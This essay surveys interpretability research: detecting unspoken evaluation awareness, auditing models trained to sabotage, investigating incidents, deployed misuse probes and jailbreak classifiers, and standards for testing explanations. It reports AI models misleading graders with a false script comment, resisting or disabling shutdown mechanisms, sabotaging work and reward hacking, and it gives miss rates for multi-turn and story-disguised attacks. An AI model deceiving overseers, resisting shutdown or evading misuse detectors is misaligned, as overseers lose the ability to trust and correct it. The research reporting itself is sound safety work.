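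To check whether the chosen direction includes caution, which a comparison with random directions wouldn't reveal, researchers could subtract it while the model handles requests it already treats as real. If misbehaviour rose there too, side effects would explain at least part of the 8%. Researchers could also make the test more realistic without changing the activations. Similar misbehaviour under both methods would be much better evidence than either result alone.

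Even without side effects, 8% wouldn't be the rate in ordinary use, because the steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness and the test scenarios were unusually tempting. The result is most useful as a reason not to trust the 0%, which a developer can act on without knowing the true rate.

In its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to look for unexpressed awareness of being tested. In one test, the model declined an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. It wrote nothing about being tested, but an NLA explanation of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

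Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this more systematically. They read 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any explanation referred to a test. They counted 16% of transcripts as aware in a test of destructive coding, in which the model never mentioned being tested, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users. If the measure works, steering the model towards evaluation awareness should raise it, and steering the model away or making the tests more realistic should lower it. Steering had both effects, and rewriting the tests lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 cases, although some of the differences were too small to mean much.

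These results support using the measure to compare tests, but the percentages depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. In the blackmail test, the NLAs found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. A reference to a test doesn't show that the model behaved differently because of it. On a well-known coding benchmark, NLAs found awareness on 26% of problems, in some cases because an explanation named the benchmark. A model can recognise a benchmark and still do its best to solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test might also work, though a deceptive model could lie.

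Some pre-release audits need no internal methods. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. Bowman, who didn't know which models were which, identified all five within two hours by reading reports and the most suspicious transcripts. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. However, the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, and some of the saboteurs wrote openly about wanting to sabotage Anthropic.

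### Investigating particular incidents

Sometimes a developer already has an example of bad behaviour and wants to know its cause. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA explanations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

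This is one of the best examples of internal methods working on a real model. Nobody had planted the fault, and the explanations suggested a cause that researchers could confirm independently. A program that compared the languages of each prompt and its answer would have found the same examples, but only if someone had thought to write it.

In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. This could have alarmed an auditor, but a second internal method, circuit tracing, kept the researchers from over-interpreting it. Circuit tracing showed that the model had already worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that result more than on the tool's.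 The researchers concluded that the model hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

In a more worrying example from training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros but used one anyway, and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The NLA explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work. Anyone reading the script could have noticed that the line was false, but the NLA added a claim about the line's purpose, which is much harder to check.

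The same difficulty applies to the attacks and cover-ups that Lindsey cited as a reason for Anthropic's new priorities. Investigators can see from logs what a system did, but to explain why from its activations, they need independent confirmation, such as the faulty training examples in the Russian case or an experiment that changes the supposed cause.

Such an experiment can be done without using a model's internals. Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, had found that models working through a set of tasks sometimes disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down. This looked like a drive for self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and found that the model was treating the tasks as its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took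 priority, the resistance disappeared. A model with a simple drive for self-preservation would be expected to keep resisting, so changing the prompt tested the explanation as directly as steering could have.

That explanation may not cover other models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, which differed greatly in how often they resisted shutdown. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter instructions reduced resistance in most cases, but Grok 4's rose from 93% to 97%. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes other experiments in which Gemini 3 Flash sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to protect another AI system, although the prompts didn't stress completing a task.

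A commenter on the DeepMind team's post objected that the real concern was the model's reasoning, since a model that resists shutdown to avoid interrupting a task may do other harmful things for the same reason. This is a fair point about the danger, but it accepts the team's explanation of why the model resisted, and the team found that explanation without looking inside the model.

### Planted and natural objectives

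Most of the scored evidence comes from objectives that researchers planted, and these may be unusually easy to find. Marks and colleagues trained their model on documents that explicitly described its objective. A model outside such an experiment might acquire a similar objective through thousands of slightly mistaken rewards, without any document mentioning it. Searching the training data would then be much less useful, and so would SAE features that researchers have to interpret by reading that data.

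NLAs can work without the data, so they might keep more of their advantage. They might still lose some of it, because a natural objective might have no name. The model organism had learned phrases such as "reward model biases" from the documents, which gave the verbaliser suitable words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that activations may contain some information that a model is unable to put into words.

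Planting an objective can also help black-box methods find it. Models trained from documents were much more likely to reveal their behaviour when they continued ordinary text, the format they had learned it in. Narrow fine-tuning leaves concentrated traces in a network, which should help methods that compare a model before and after training. AuditBench's tools ranked differently on models trained in different ways, so the ranking on planted objectives may not hold for natural ones.

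### A contest that could settle it

A better contest would use objectives that models learn from flawed rewards. One team could train 40 models by reinforcement learning, 30 of them with scoring errors that a model can exploit. No training document would describe the errors. For example, a scorer might favour answers about medicine, law and finance that discourage users from seeking a second opinion. Of these 30 models, the team would keep only those that extended the habit to subjects outside their training, such as car repairs, because the others would have learned a set of habits rather than a general objective. The team would train the other ten models with correct rewards to measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

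The organisers would randomly assign auditing agents to two groups. Both would have the best black-box tools, including the model's written reasoning and continuations outside the chat format. One group would also have NLAs, SAEs and steering, with the layers and settings fixed beforehand on other models. Both groups would get the same computing budget, because an NLA generates hundreds of tokens to explain a single activation. Half of the agents in each group would have access to the training data.

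Each agent would have to name the objective and predict how the model would behave in ten new situations, so a vague answer such as "it tries to please someone" wouldn't count as a success. Agents would submit their conclusions separately from their evidence so that the judges wouldn't know which tools each agent had used.

The contest would need about 390 independent audits per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in success from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated audits of one model aren't fully independent, so the organisers might need more than 40 models to detect a difference that small.

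If the group with internal tools did clearly better even without training data, and raised no more false alarms, internal methods would be finding objectives the others miss. If it did better only with the data, the tools would mainly be helping agents search. If both groups did equally well, developers could rely on black-box audits for objectives of this kind, at least until models became better at hiding them. The organisers could find out when that happens by repeating the contest with the same flawed rewards on each new generation of models.

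## Do tools in commercial use show that the field understands networks?

People try to misuse a released model every day, so developers need a detector cheap enough to run on every conversation. A second language model could read them all, but one as capable as the first may double the cost of the service. A probe adds very little cost because it reads activations that the first model already computes. Google and Anthropic have both deployed such probes, and the Japanese technology company Rakuten uses a related tool to find personal information in customers' messages.

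### Google's probes for cyber-attacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble those made in ordinary security work. For example, a student's question about how hackers got into Equifax in 2017 may be nearly the same as a criminal's question about a company they plan to rob.

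The probe reads activations from the middle layer. A small network gives each token a score, and the probe must combine these into one score for the whole prompt. Averaging works badly on long prompts. Suppose a 900,000-token prompt contains a 500-token request for malware that scores +8 per token, and the rest is harmless code that scores −2 per token. The average is −1.99, almost the same as the −2 for harmless code alone. The researchers' preferred probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest, which here is +8.

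But a long prompt contains hundreds of thousands of such runs, and any of them could raise a false alarm. One version that used the highest single-token scores caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

The table compares the preferred probe with a simple linear probe that averages its scores and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers asked to classify the prompts.

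| Error | Averaging linear probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary short prompt | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags an ordinary long prompt | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Misses a short attack | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Misses a long attack | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Misses a known jailbreak | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
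| Misses an attack spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Misses an attack disguised as a story | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probe beat Flash on long attacks and known jailbreaks, but it missed about twice as many of the attacks in the last two rows. The researchers also combined all the errors into one figure that counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash's combined error was slightly lower, at 2.04% against the probe's 2.64%, although a caption in the paper describes the probes as better than language models. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

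In the best arrangement, the probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash. This gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone, but the error bars are wide, so the gain in accuracy may not be real. There is still a real saving from running Flash on so few prompts.

Kramár and colleagues say these findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. The error rates come from test sets, so they don't show how often those probes are wrong in ordinary use. The researchers also admit that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

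### Anthropic's classifiers and what they cost

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards against jailbreaks meant to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations from every layer while Claude writes its answer. If the probe's score gets too high, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

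In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial that doesn't affect users. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. In a separate test, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours making about 198,000 attempts to break the system. They found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. Anthropic's previous system, which had no probe, had about 0.009 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. At that rate, testers would have found about 1.7 in the same number of attempts, so finding one doesn't show that the new system is more robust.

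The reduction in cost is much clearer. Suppose a developer spends $10,000 a day running a chatbot.

1. Anthropic's original system of this kind added about 23% to computing costs, or $2,300.
2. The previous system, a cascade of two language models, cost 27.8% as much as the original, or $639. About 77% of this ($492) went on a small model that read everything. The other $147 went on a larger model, which read the 10% of traffic that the small one passed on.
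3. If a nearly free probe replaces the small model, the $492 disappears. The probe also passes on 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, so the $147 falls to $81.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the new system costs 3.5% as much as the original, or $80.50. The probe's low cost and more selective screening therefore account for practically all of the final saving. The dollar amounts are approximate because the 23% comes from an earlier version of the original system, but $80.50 is 0.8% of the chatbot's running costs, which is close to Anthropic's figure of about 1% for the added cost.

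Fortune reported in February 2026 that Anthropic was also deploying probes to flag possible cyber misuse as Claude generates its responses. SC Media added that the company might begin blocking malicious traffic in real time, which it expected to cause difficulties for some legitimate security researchers.

### Rakuten's detector of personal information

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. It didn't want to train a detector on customers' real details, so it needed artificial training examples.

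Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, built the detector. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) explains that a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message alongside the main model. An SAE turns Llama's activations at each token into features, and a classifier uses these to predict whether the token is part of a personal detail.

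Rakuten has deployed a detector of personal details that uses a Llama model. Goodfire reports that the detector has an F1 score of 96%, which combines the share of personal details it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The same Llama model scored 51% when Goodfire prompted it to find the details. Some larger models did about as well as the detector when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much.

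The jump from 51% to 96% exaggerates what the activations contribute, because the detector was trained on labelled examples, unlike the prompted model. A fairer comparison is with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task. DeBERTa found as many complete details as the SAE detector, and more when partial matches counted. Goodfire says fine-tuning is sometimes the better choice. It argues for probes because a company can add new ones for other kinds of information at almost no extra running cost.

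This is the study that Nanda and colleagues mentioned as an exception to the poor record of SAE probes. The SAE probe handled the change from artificial to real messages better than ordinary probes did, an advantage Smith and colleagues had hoped to find but didn't. Goodfire was surprised too. It suggests that the data changed more than in earlier studies, that its SAE had fewer features, or that Japanese text made the difference, since the SAE probe had no advantage on English alone. These are reasonable guesses, but Goodfire made them after seeing the result. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with two Goodfire staff, include personal information among the tasks on which SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations.

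### What a working probe shows

All three detectors depend on a model representing attacks or addresses in a form simple enough for a small classifier to read, even though nobody trained the model to detect them. This claim about networks could have been false. Anthropic's probe only computes a weighted sum of activations, yet it did almost as well as the classifier made from Haiku 4.5 on a collection of old jailbreak attempts. That is good evidence that something closely related to harmful content lies along a direction in the model's activations.

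The probe and the Haiku classifier also made fairly different mistakes, and combining them worked better than combining two language-model classifiers. This suggests that the activations hold some information that a separate model misses when it reads the text, although two classifiers of the same type would probably agree more anyway.

However, this evidence supports only the weakest kind of claim about a feature, that someone can read it from the activations. It doesn't show that Gemini uses the information, or how it determines that a request is malicious. Even showing that the model *learned* the representation would require a control like Heap and colleagues' random networks, because a probe on a random network might also catch some attacks. The difference in performance between the two probes would show what training contributed.

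The way Google improved its probe is also evidence against crediting understanding. The important change was to how the probe combines its scores, and it was made because of the arithmetic of long prompts. Kramár's team also gave the design problem to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from an existing probe design, AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 others and arrived at a similar solution, with a weighted error of 2.53%. Some of the later programs contained comments about "Holographic Attention" that the researchers struggled to understand. The search used no theory of how Gemini represents attacks, but it did about as well as a team of interpretability researchers.

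As with the homework service's probe, developers can rely on these detectors without knowing the mechanism behind what they detect, so the spread of probes isn't evidence that anyone has found that mechanism.

### A possible biomarker for Alzheimer's disease

Interpretability could also be useful if people learned something new about the world from a network. Goodfire's main example comes from Pleiades, a model made by the biotechnology company Prima Mente. According to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, Pleiades has 7 billion weights and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of DNA data. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood, and Pleiades can use these to help detect Alzheimer's disease.

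Goodfire reported in January 2026 that patterns in the length of the fragments dominated the model's decisions. Its researchers then used this finding to build a much simpler classifier, which generalised better to an independent group of people than the types of biomarker already described in the literature. Goodfire calls this, on its *Life Sciences* page, the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks).

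The result is more credible because it held up in an independent group. The length of DNA fragments can depend on how a laboratory handles its blood samples, and a pattern that came only from one laboratory's methods would probably have failed elsewhere. But the companies ran this test themselves, and Goodfire describes its researchers as embedded in Prima Mente's team. No outside researchers seem to have confirmed the biomarker yet, so it remains a promising hypothesis.

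It is also unclear how much the hypothesis depended on examining the model's internals. Cancer researchers had already used fragment lengths to look for tumours, so someone might have tried them for Alzheimer's anyway. To test whether the internals were needed, researchers could give an ordinary statistical model a list of simple measurements and see whether it also selected fragment length. They could also change the fragment lengths in Pleiades's input and record how its output changed, without looking inside it.

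Goodfire's other work in biology is at an earlier stage or harder to evaluate. It has broken down a DNA model from the Arc Institute into features, and it has published predictions, with explanations, for all 4.2 million genetic variants in ClinVar, a public database that links variants to disease. These predictions could become a very good test if Goodfire leaves them unchanged while geneticists learn the effects of more variants. Goodfire is also working with the Mayo Clinic and hopes to find new biomarkers in genomic models, but it has described its aims more than its results.

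### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its activations for chess ideas that people didn't already have, and tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

They first looked for directions that separated the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position from lines its search had rejected. They then kept only the directions that were teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of the network chose better moves after training on positions that illustrated them. A direction also had to be new, which they judged by whether it was easier to construct from activations on AlphaZero's own games than on human games. For each remaining direction, they chose positions where it was especially strong to use as puzzles.

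Four grandmasters attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations without any verbal explanation of the ideas, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same directions. All four scored higher the second time, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each round had roughly a dozen puzzles, so the smallest gain is about one more correct answer.

This is a remarkable result, because very few methods of any kind can improve a top grandmaster's play in an afternoon or two of study. But there was no control group, so the players may have improved because they got used to the format or learned in a general way that AlphaZero often plays strange, patient moves. A second group could study equally difficult positions in which AlphaZero and a weaker engine choose different moves, selected without using AlphaZero's activations. If that group improved just as much, studying a very strong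 player would be enough to explain the gains. The internal analysis would explain the extra improvement if the first group improved more, and only on puzzles that illustrated the directions it had studied.

### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

Goodfire sells a platform called Silico, with versions for language models, the life sciences, and robotics and vision. It has also developed probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating. This signal may well make a useful alarm, but a probe can't establish the title's claim that models know they are cheating, because a signal can accompany cheating without representing the fact that it is cheating.

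OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026), OpenAI's staff struggled over the summer to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times. A companion newsletter, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

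The talks did not lead to a sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable another way. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine its models from inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's staff, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

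A price of $5 billion is weak evidence that interpretability works, since buyers also pay for talented staff and for what they hope a technology will become. OpenAI's reason for being interested is more informative. After the breaches, it needed to know why its models had behaved as they did. Mechanistic interpretability promises that kind of explanation, which a probe alone can't provide. If Goodfire identifies the cause of some unwanted behaviour during training, and the behaviour disappears when OpenAI removes that cause, the explanation will have been useful in a way that a detector couldn't be.

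### Which of these tools needed a mechanism?

None of the detectors shows that the field understands networks. Google's and Anthropic's depend only on the activations containing the relevant information. Rakuten's used an SAE, a tool that came out of research on superposition, and it seems to have helped. But the fine-tuned DeBERTa could have done the same job, and building the detector didn't require knowing how Llama recognises an address.

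The biomarker and the chess puzzles come closer to showing understanding, because people took something from a network's internals and used it elsewhere. But they took only a measurement that was important to Pleiades's predictions and a set of positions that were important to AlphaZero's play. The classifier and the grandmasters could use these without anyone knowing the steps either network takes to reach its decisions.

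Researchers could use the attacks that Google's probe misses to show that knowing a network's steps is useful in practice. The probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns. Suppose researchers traced how Gemini connects an innocent first request with a later one, and found that it represents the user's overall aim at the end of each turn, in a later layer than the one the probe reads. They could predict that a new probe at that spot would miss far fewer of these attacks but just as many short ones. They could also predict that the new probe would stop working if they blocked the attention heads that carry information from one turn to the next, but not if they blocked the same number of other heads.

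AlphaEvolve should get the same examples and computing budget to design a rival probe. If the probe based on the mechanism missed 10% of new attacks of this kind and AlphaEvolve's missed 20%, with the same number of false alarms, Google would have a good reason to fund circuit tracing. If both did equally well, the account of the mechanism might still be correct, but Google could build its detector without it.

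## Standards that would make interpretability claims testable

Google can score a misuse probe by counting the attacks it misses, but there is no equally obvious way to score an explanation of how Gemini recognises an attack. Since 2022, researchers have proposed several ways to score such explanations. The older proposals differ in what an explanation must predict. The newer ones are mostly meant to stop researchers from changing the test after they see the result.

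### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed causal scrubbing in 2022. The researcher first writes down a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for a behaviour and what information each part carries. The researcher then replaces the activations of all the other parts with activations from other inputs, since those parts are irrelevant if the hypothesis is right. The parts that matter also get new activations, but only from inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis.

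Suppose the hypothesis is that one part of the model encodes only which state the city is in when the model reads the Dallas sentence. The model should then still answer "Austin" if the activations in that part are replaced with activations from a sentence about Houston. It should also still answer "Austin" if the activations in parts that supposedly don't matter are replaced with activations from a sentence about Oakland.

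The score is the share of the model's performance that remains after scrubbing. If the model's normal loss is 2.0, its loss with everything shuffled is 5.0, and its loss after scrubbing is 2.6, the score is (5.0 − 2.6)/(5.0 − 2.0), or 80%. When the Redwood team tested the usual account of induction heads on a small model, that account recovered only about a third of the performance. A revised account that let the heads use more kinds of information recovered most of it.

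The hypothesis that every part matters and carries all the information is useless, but it gets a perfect score because the researcher replaces nothing and the loss stays the same. A score therefore means little without some measure of how much the hypothesis rules out. Errors can also cancel, for instance when a hypothesis omits one component that helps the right answer and another that hurts it equally. And some rival hypotheses permit the same replacements. Dallas and Houston share both a state and a state capital, so scrubbing can't show whether the spot carries "Texas" or already carries "Austin".

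### Simulation scoring

Simulation scoring tests a description of a single neuron. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and write a short description. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Of 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 had a description that scored 0.8 or more. Goodfire's more demanding version puts the predictions back into the model.

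A description can achieve a high correlation by naming something that usually accompanies the real cause. Suppose a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado, and 20 of 100 test passages mention it. If skiing comes up in 18 of those 20 and in two of the other 80, the description "skiing" has a correlation of 0.875 with the neuron's activity. Passages about skiing in Utah would expose the mistake, but only if someone thinks to include them. Correlation also ignores scale, so predictions that are always half the true value get a perfect score.

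### Proofs of performance

In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues suggested measuring understanding by the length of a proof. They trained small transformers to name the largest number in a short list, then proved a lower bound on each network's accuracy.

A network trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 has about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running it on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. Someone who knows that the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it can instead check those two properties in the weights. This takes far less computation, but the accuracy it guarantees may be lower than the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave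 better guarantees.

Of these standards, a proven guarantee about the network's accuracy is the hardest to meet with a wrong explanation. A proof built on a wrong explanation is still valid, but it guarantees very little, perhaps only that the accuracy is above zero. Even a good guarantee, though, doesn't rule out another mechanism in the network that would give the same answers.

Because of this rigour, the method has worked only on very small networks. Every approximation in an explanation leaves small errors with no pattern that a proof could use. A proof therefore has to allow for all of them pushing in the worst direction, which over many layers makes the guarantee useless.

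### Beating random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety non-profit, asks for an estimate instead of a proof. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why with an example. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the overall probability by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

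ARC's standard is based on the error of ordinary sampling. If a researcher runs a network on *N* random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is

(variance of the output) / *N*

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets someone estimate the average at least as accurately with the same amount of computation. The estimate must also be "mechanistic", meaning derived from the network's structure rather than generalised from sampled outputs. ARC admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

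The first version of the conjecture had a loophole, because an "explanation" could just state the answer. To fix this, ARC sets part of the input at random and asks for the average over the rest. An explanation can't list the average for every possible setting, so it has to contain something more general. But ARC expects explanations of large networks to be unreadable to people, and wants an algorithm to use them. An estimator could therefore pass this test, and be very useful, without any human understanding the network.

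Results so far show that this standard is hard to meet. In *AlgZoo*, ARC researchers studied tiny networks trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 weights, they calculated from the weights that it would err on about one in 13,000 lists. This took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. For a network with 32 weights, their method roughly matched sampling. For one with 432 weights, they described what some of the 16 neurons compute and built a better network by hand, but they couldn't use this understanding to estimate the original network's accuracy competitively with sampling.

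One close estimate wouldn't be enough, because a person who guesses that a network is 95% accurate will sometimes be right. ARC therefore averages a method's error over many versions of the network, made by adding noise to the weights or, preferably, by retraining.

A network's expected output is easier to estimate when the network is untrained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculated how the means, variances and more complicated statistics of the activations change from layer to layer. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons and random weights, their method beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The advantage shrinks with depth. ARC opened a contest in 2026 to find a better method.

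The first phase used networks with 32 layers. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, one of ARC's methods beat sampling 46-fold at four layers but only 1.3-fold at 32. The best published entries relied on improved forms of sampling, though the teams at the top of the leaderboard published nothing. The second phase used networks four times as wide and half as deep. ARC's researchers expect the error to depend on the ratio of depth to width, so these networks should suit their approach better.

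One contest participant cut the squared error of a simple analytic estimate by about two thirds by multiplying the estimate by 0.992. Nobody has derived that number, so the fitted constant improved the score without improving anyone's understanding. A numerical standard also depends on people comparing the right numbers. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports that another team misread a table in the starter kit, wrongly concluded that its analytic method was beating sampling, and spent most of its effort on that method.

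### Predictions and thresholds fixed in advance

None of these scores stops a researcher from trying many explanations and reporting the best. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, tries to prevent this with a procedure in three stages:

1. **Predict.** The researcher derives a measurement from the proposed mechanism, registers it, and uses it to predict something about networks that haven't yet produced any test data.
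2. **Intervene.** The researcher changes the mechanism in the weights, by different amounts and with controls for other kinds of damage.
3. **Validate.** The researcher applies the claim in a new setting without adjusting anything.

Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, a simple early design that reads a sequence one item at a time. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 missed their registered thresholds. Blind predictions for the mechanism Bugaud pursued had an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new networks. Interventions had the expected effect in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

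The 13 failures are as encouraging as the successes, because they show that the thresholds could reject something. A rival mechanism that always accompanies the proposed one could still pass the first stage, and the second stage would rule it out only if the intervention separated the two. The bigger limitation is that the test requires training many networks. Training 300 is feasible for Elman networks but not for a model as large as Gemini.

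*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows how a threshold can seem strict and still test nothing. McCann set four thresholds before analysing a transformer that tracks nested brackets and has about 104,000 weights. The table gives the results for the network McCann explained and for four retrained copies that shared its input and output weights.

| What the explanation had to match | Threshold | Original network | Retrained copies |
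|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (average divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Three of four passed |
| Weights (largest squared error) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Effects of patching (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Effects of ablation (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

On the original network, the explanation missed the first threshold and passed the other three. But the explanation was the trained network itself with labels added, so its weights were bound to match. The two correlations were also guaranteed, because McCann predicted the effects of patching with a method whose predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding. This method replaced McCann's first one, which had done badly, with negative correlations in three of five networks.

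McCann says all this plainly and treats the retrained copies as the real test for those three thresholds. The explanation failed every time on those copies. The last two rows are the same for the copies because McCann used one measurement for both. It would have helped to ask at the start what result a wrong explanation would get on each threshold.

McCann at least reported the near-miss on the first threshold as a miss. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's pretraining, has an even fuller record of its predictions. Its researchers committed every prediction and threshold to a dated file before the relevant data existed or before they read it, and later listed how each one turned out. A pilot prediction failed, but all four predictions for the main set of experiments passed, as did two of the four for publicly available models. The researchers had also named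 seven results in advance that would be serious evidence against their claims, and two of these occurred. They put tests in which the instrument or the intervention hadn't worked properly in a third category, rather than counting them as passes or failures.

### Rules for what follows from what

Other proposals concern the content of a claim more than the test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* proposes that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It rates four families of methods on these standards, and none meets all three. Probes do best on reproducibility and get a "maybe" for the other two, while SAEs fail on reproducibility. The paper's ratings are judgements about whole families of methods, so they don't show whether a particular claim is true.

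*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws rules for interpretability research from the history of neuroscience. Under these rules, researchers should say how far a result depends on how they measured it, and treat the choice to study neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis that could be wrong. They must then show that the network uses the information they found, what each part does with it, and how the parts depend on one another. Finally, they should check which findings hold under other conditions or in other networks.

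Disabling a part and seeing a behavior fail isn't enough to show what the part does. When researchers briefly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song is disrupted at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, so it exaggerates the region's role in song. Ablating part of a neural network can exaggerate that part's role in the same way.

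Hu and colleagues want researchers to return to the rules as they learn more, rather than work through them once as a checklist. For example, researchers who find that a circuit uses different attention heads in each retrained network but follows the same algorithm should revise what they are trying to explain. This is sensible advice for a research programme, but the rules have no thresholds for formally rejecting an explanation, so a careful researcher could follow all of them and still end up with a wrong one.

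Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* describes the top grade in a scheme that issues verdicts on claims. To earn it, a claim needs a complete account of every component, a new quantitative prediction that came true, and a tested limit beyond which the mechanism fails. The page's main example is a network that adds by rotation. Its tested limit is that the mechanism fails on multiplication, which is a safe prediction for a network trained only to add.

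### Running the code again

Readers usually judge a paper by its text, but the code may not do what the text describes. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) present MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that read a project's plan and report, run its code, repeat the experiments and test whether the findings extend to new data or models. They tried it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people.

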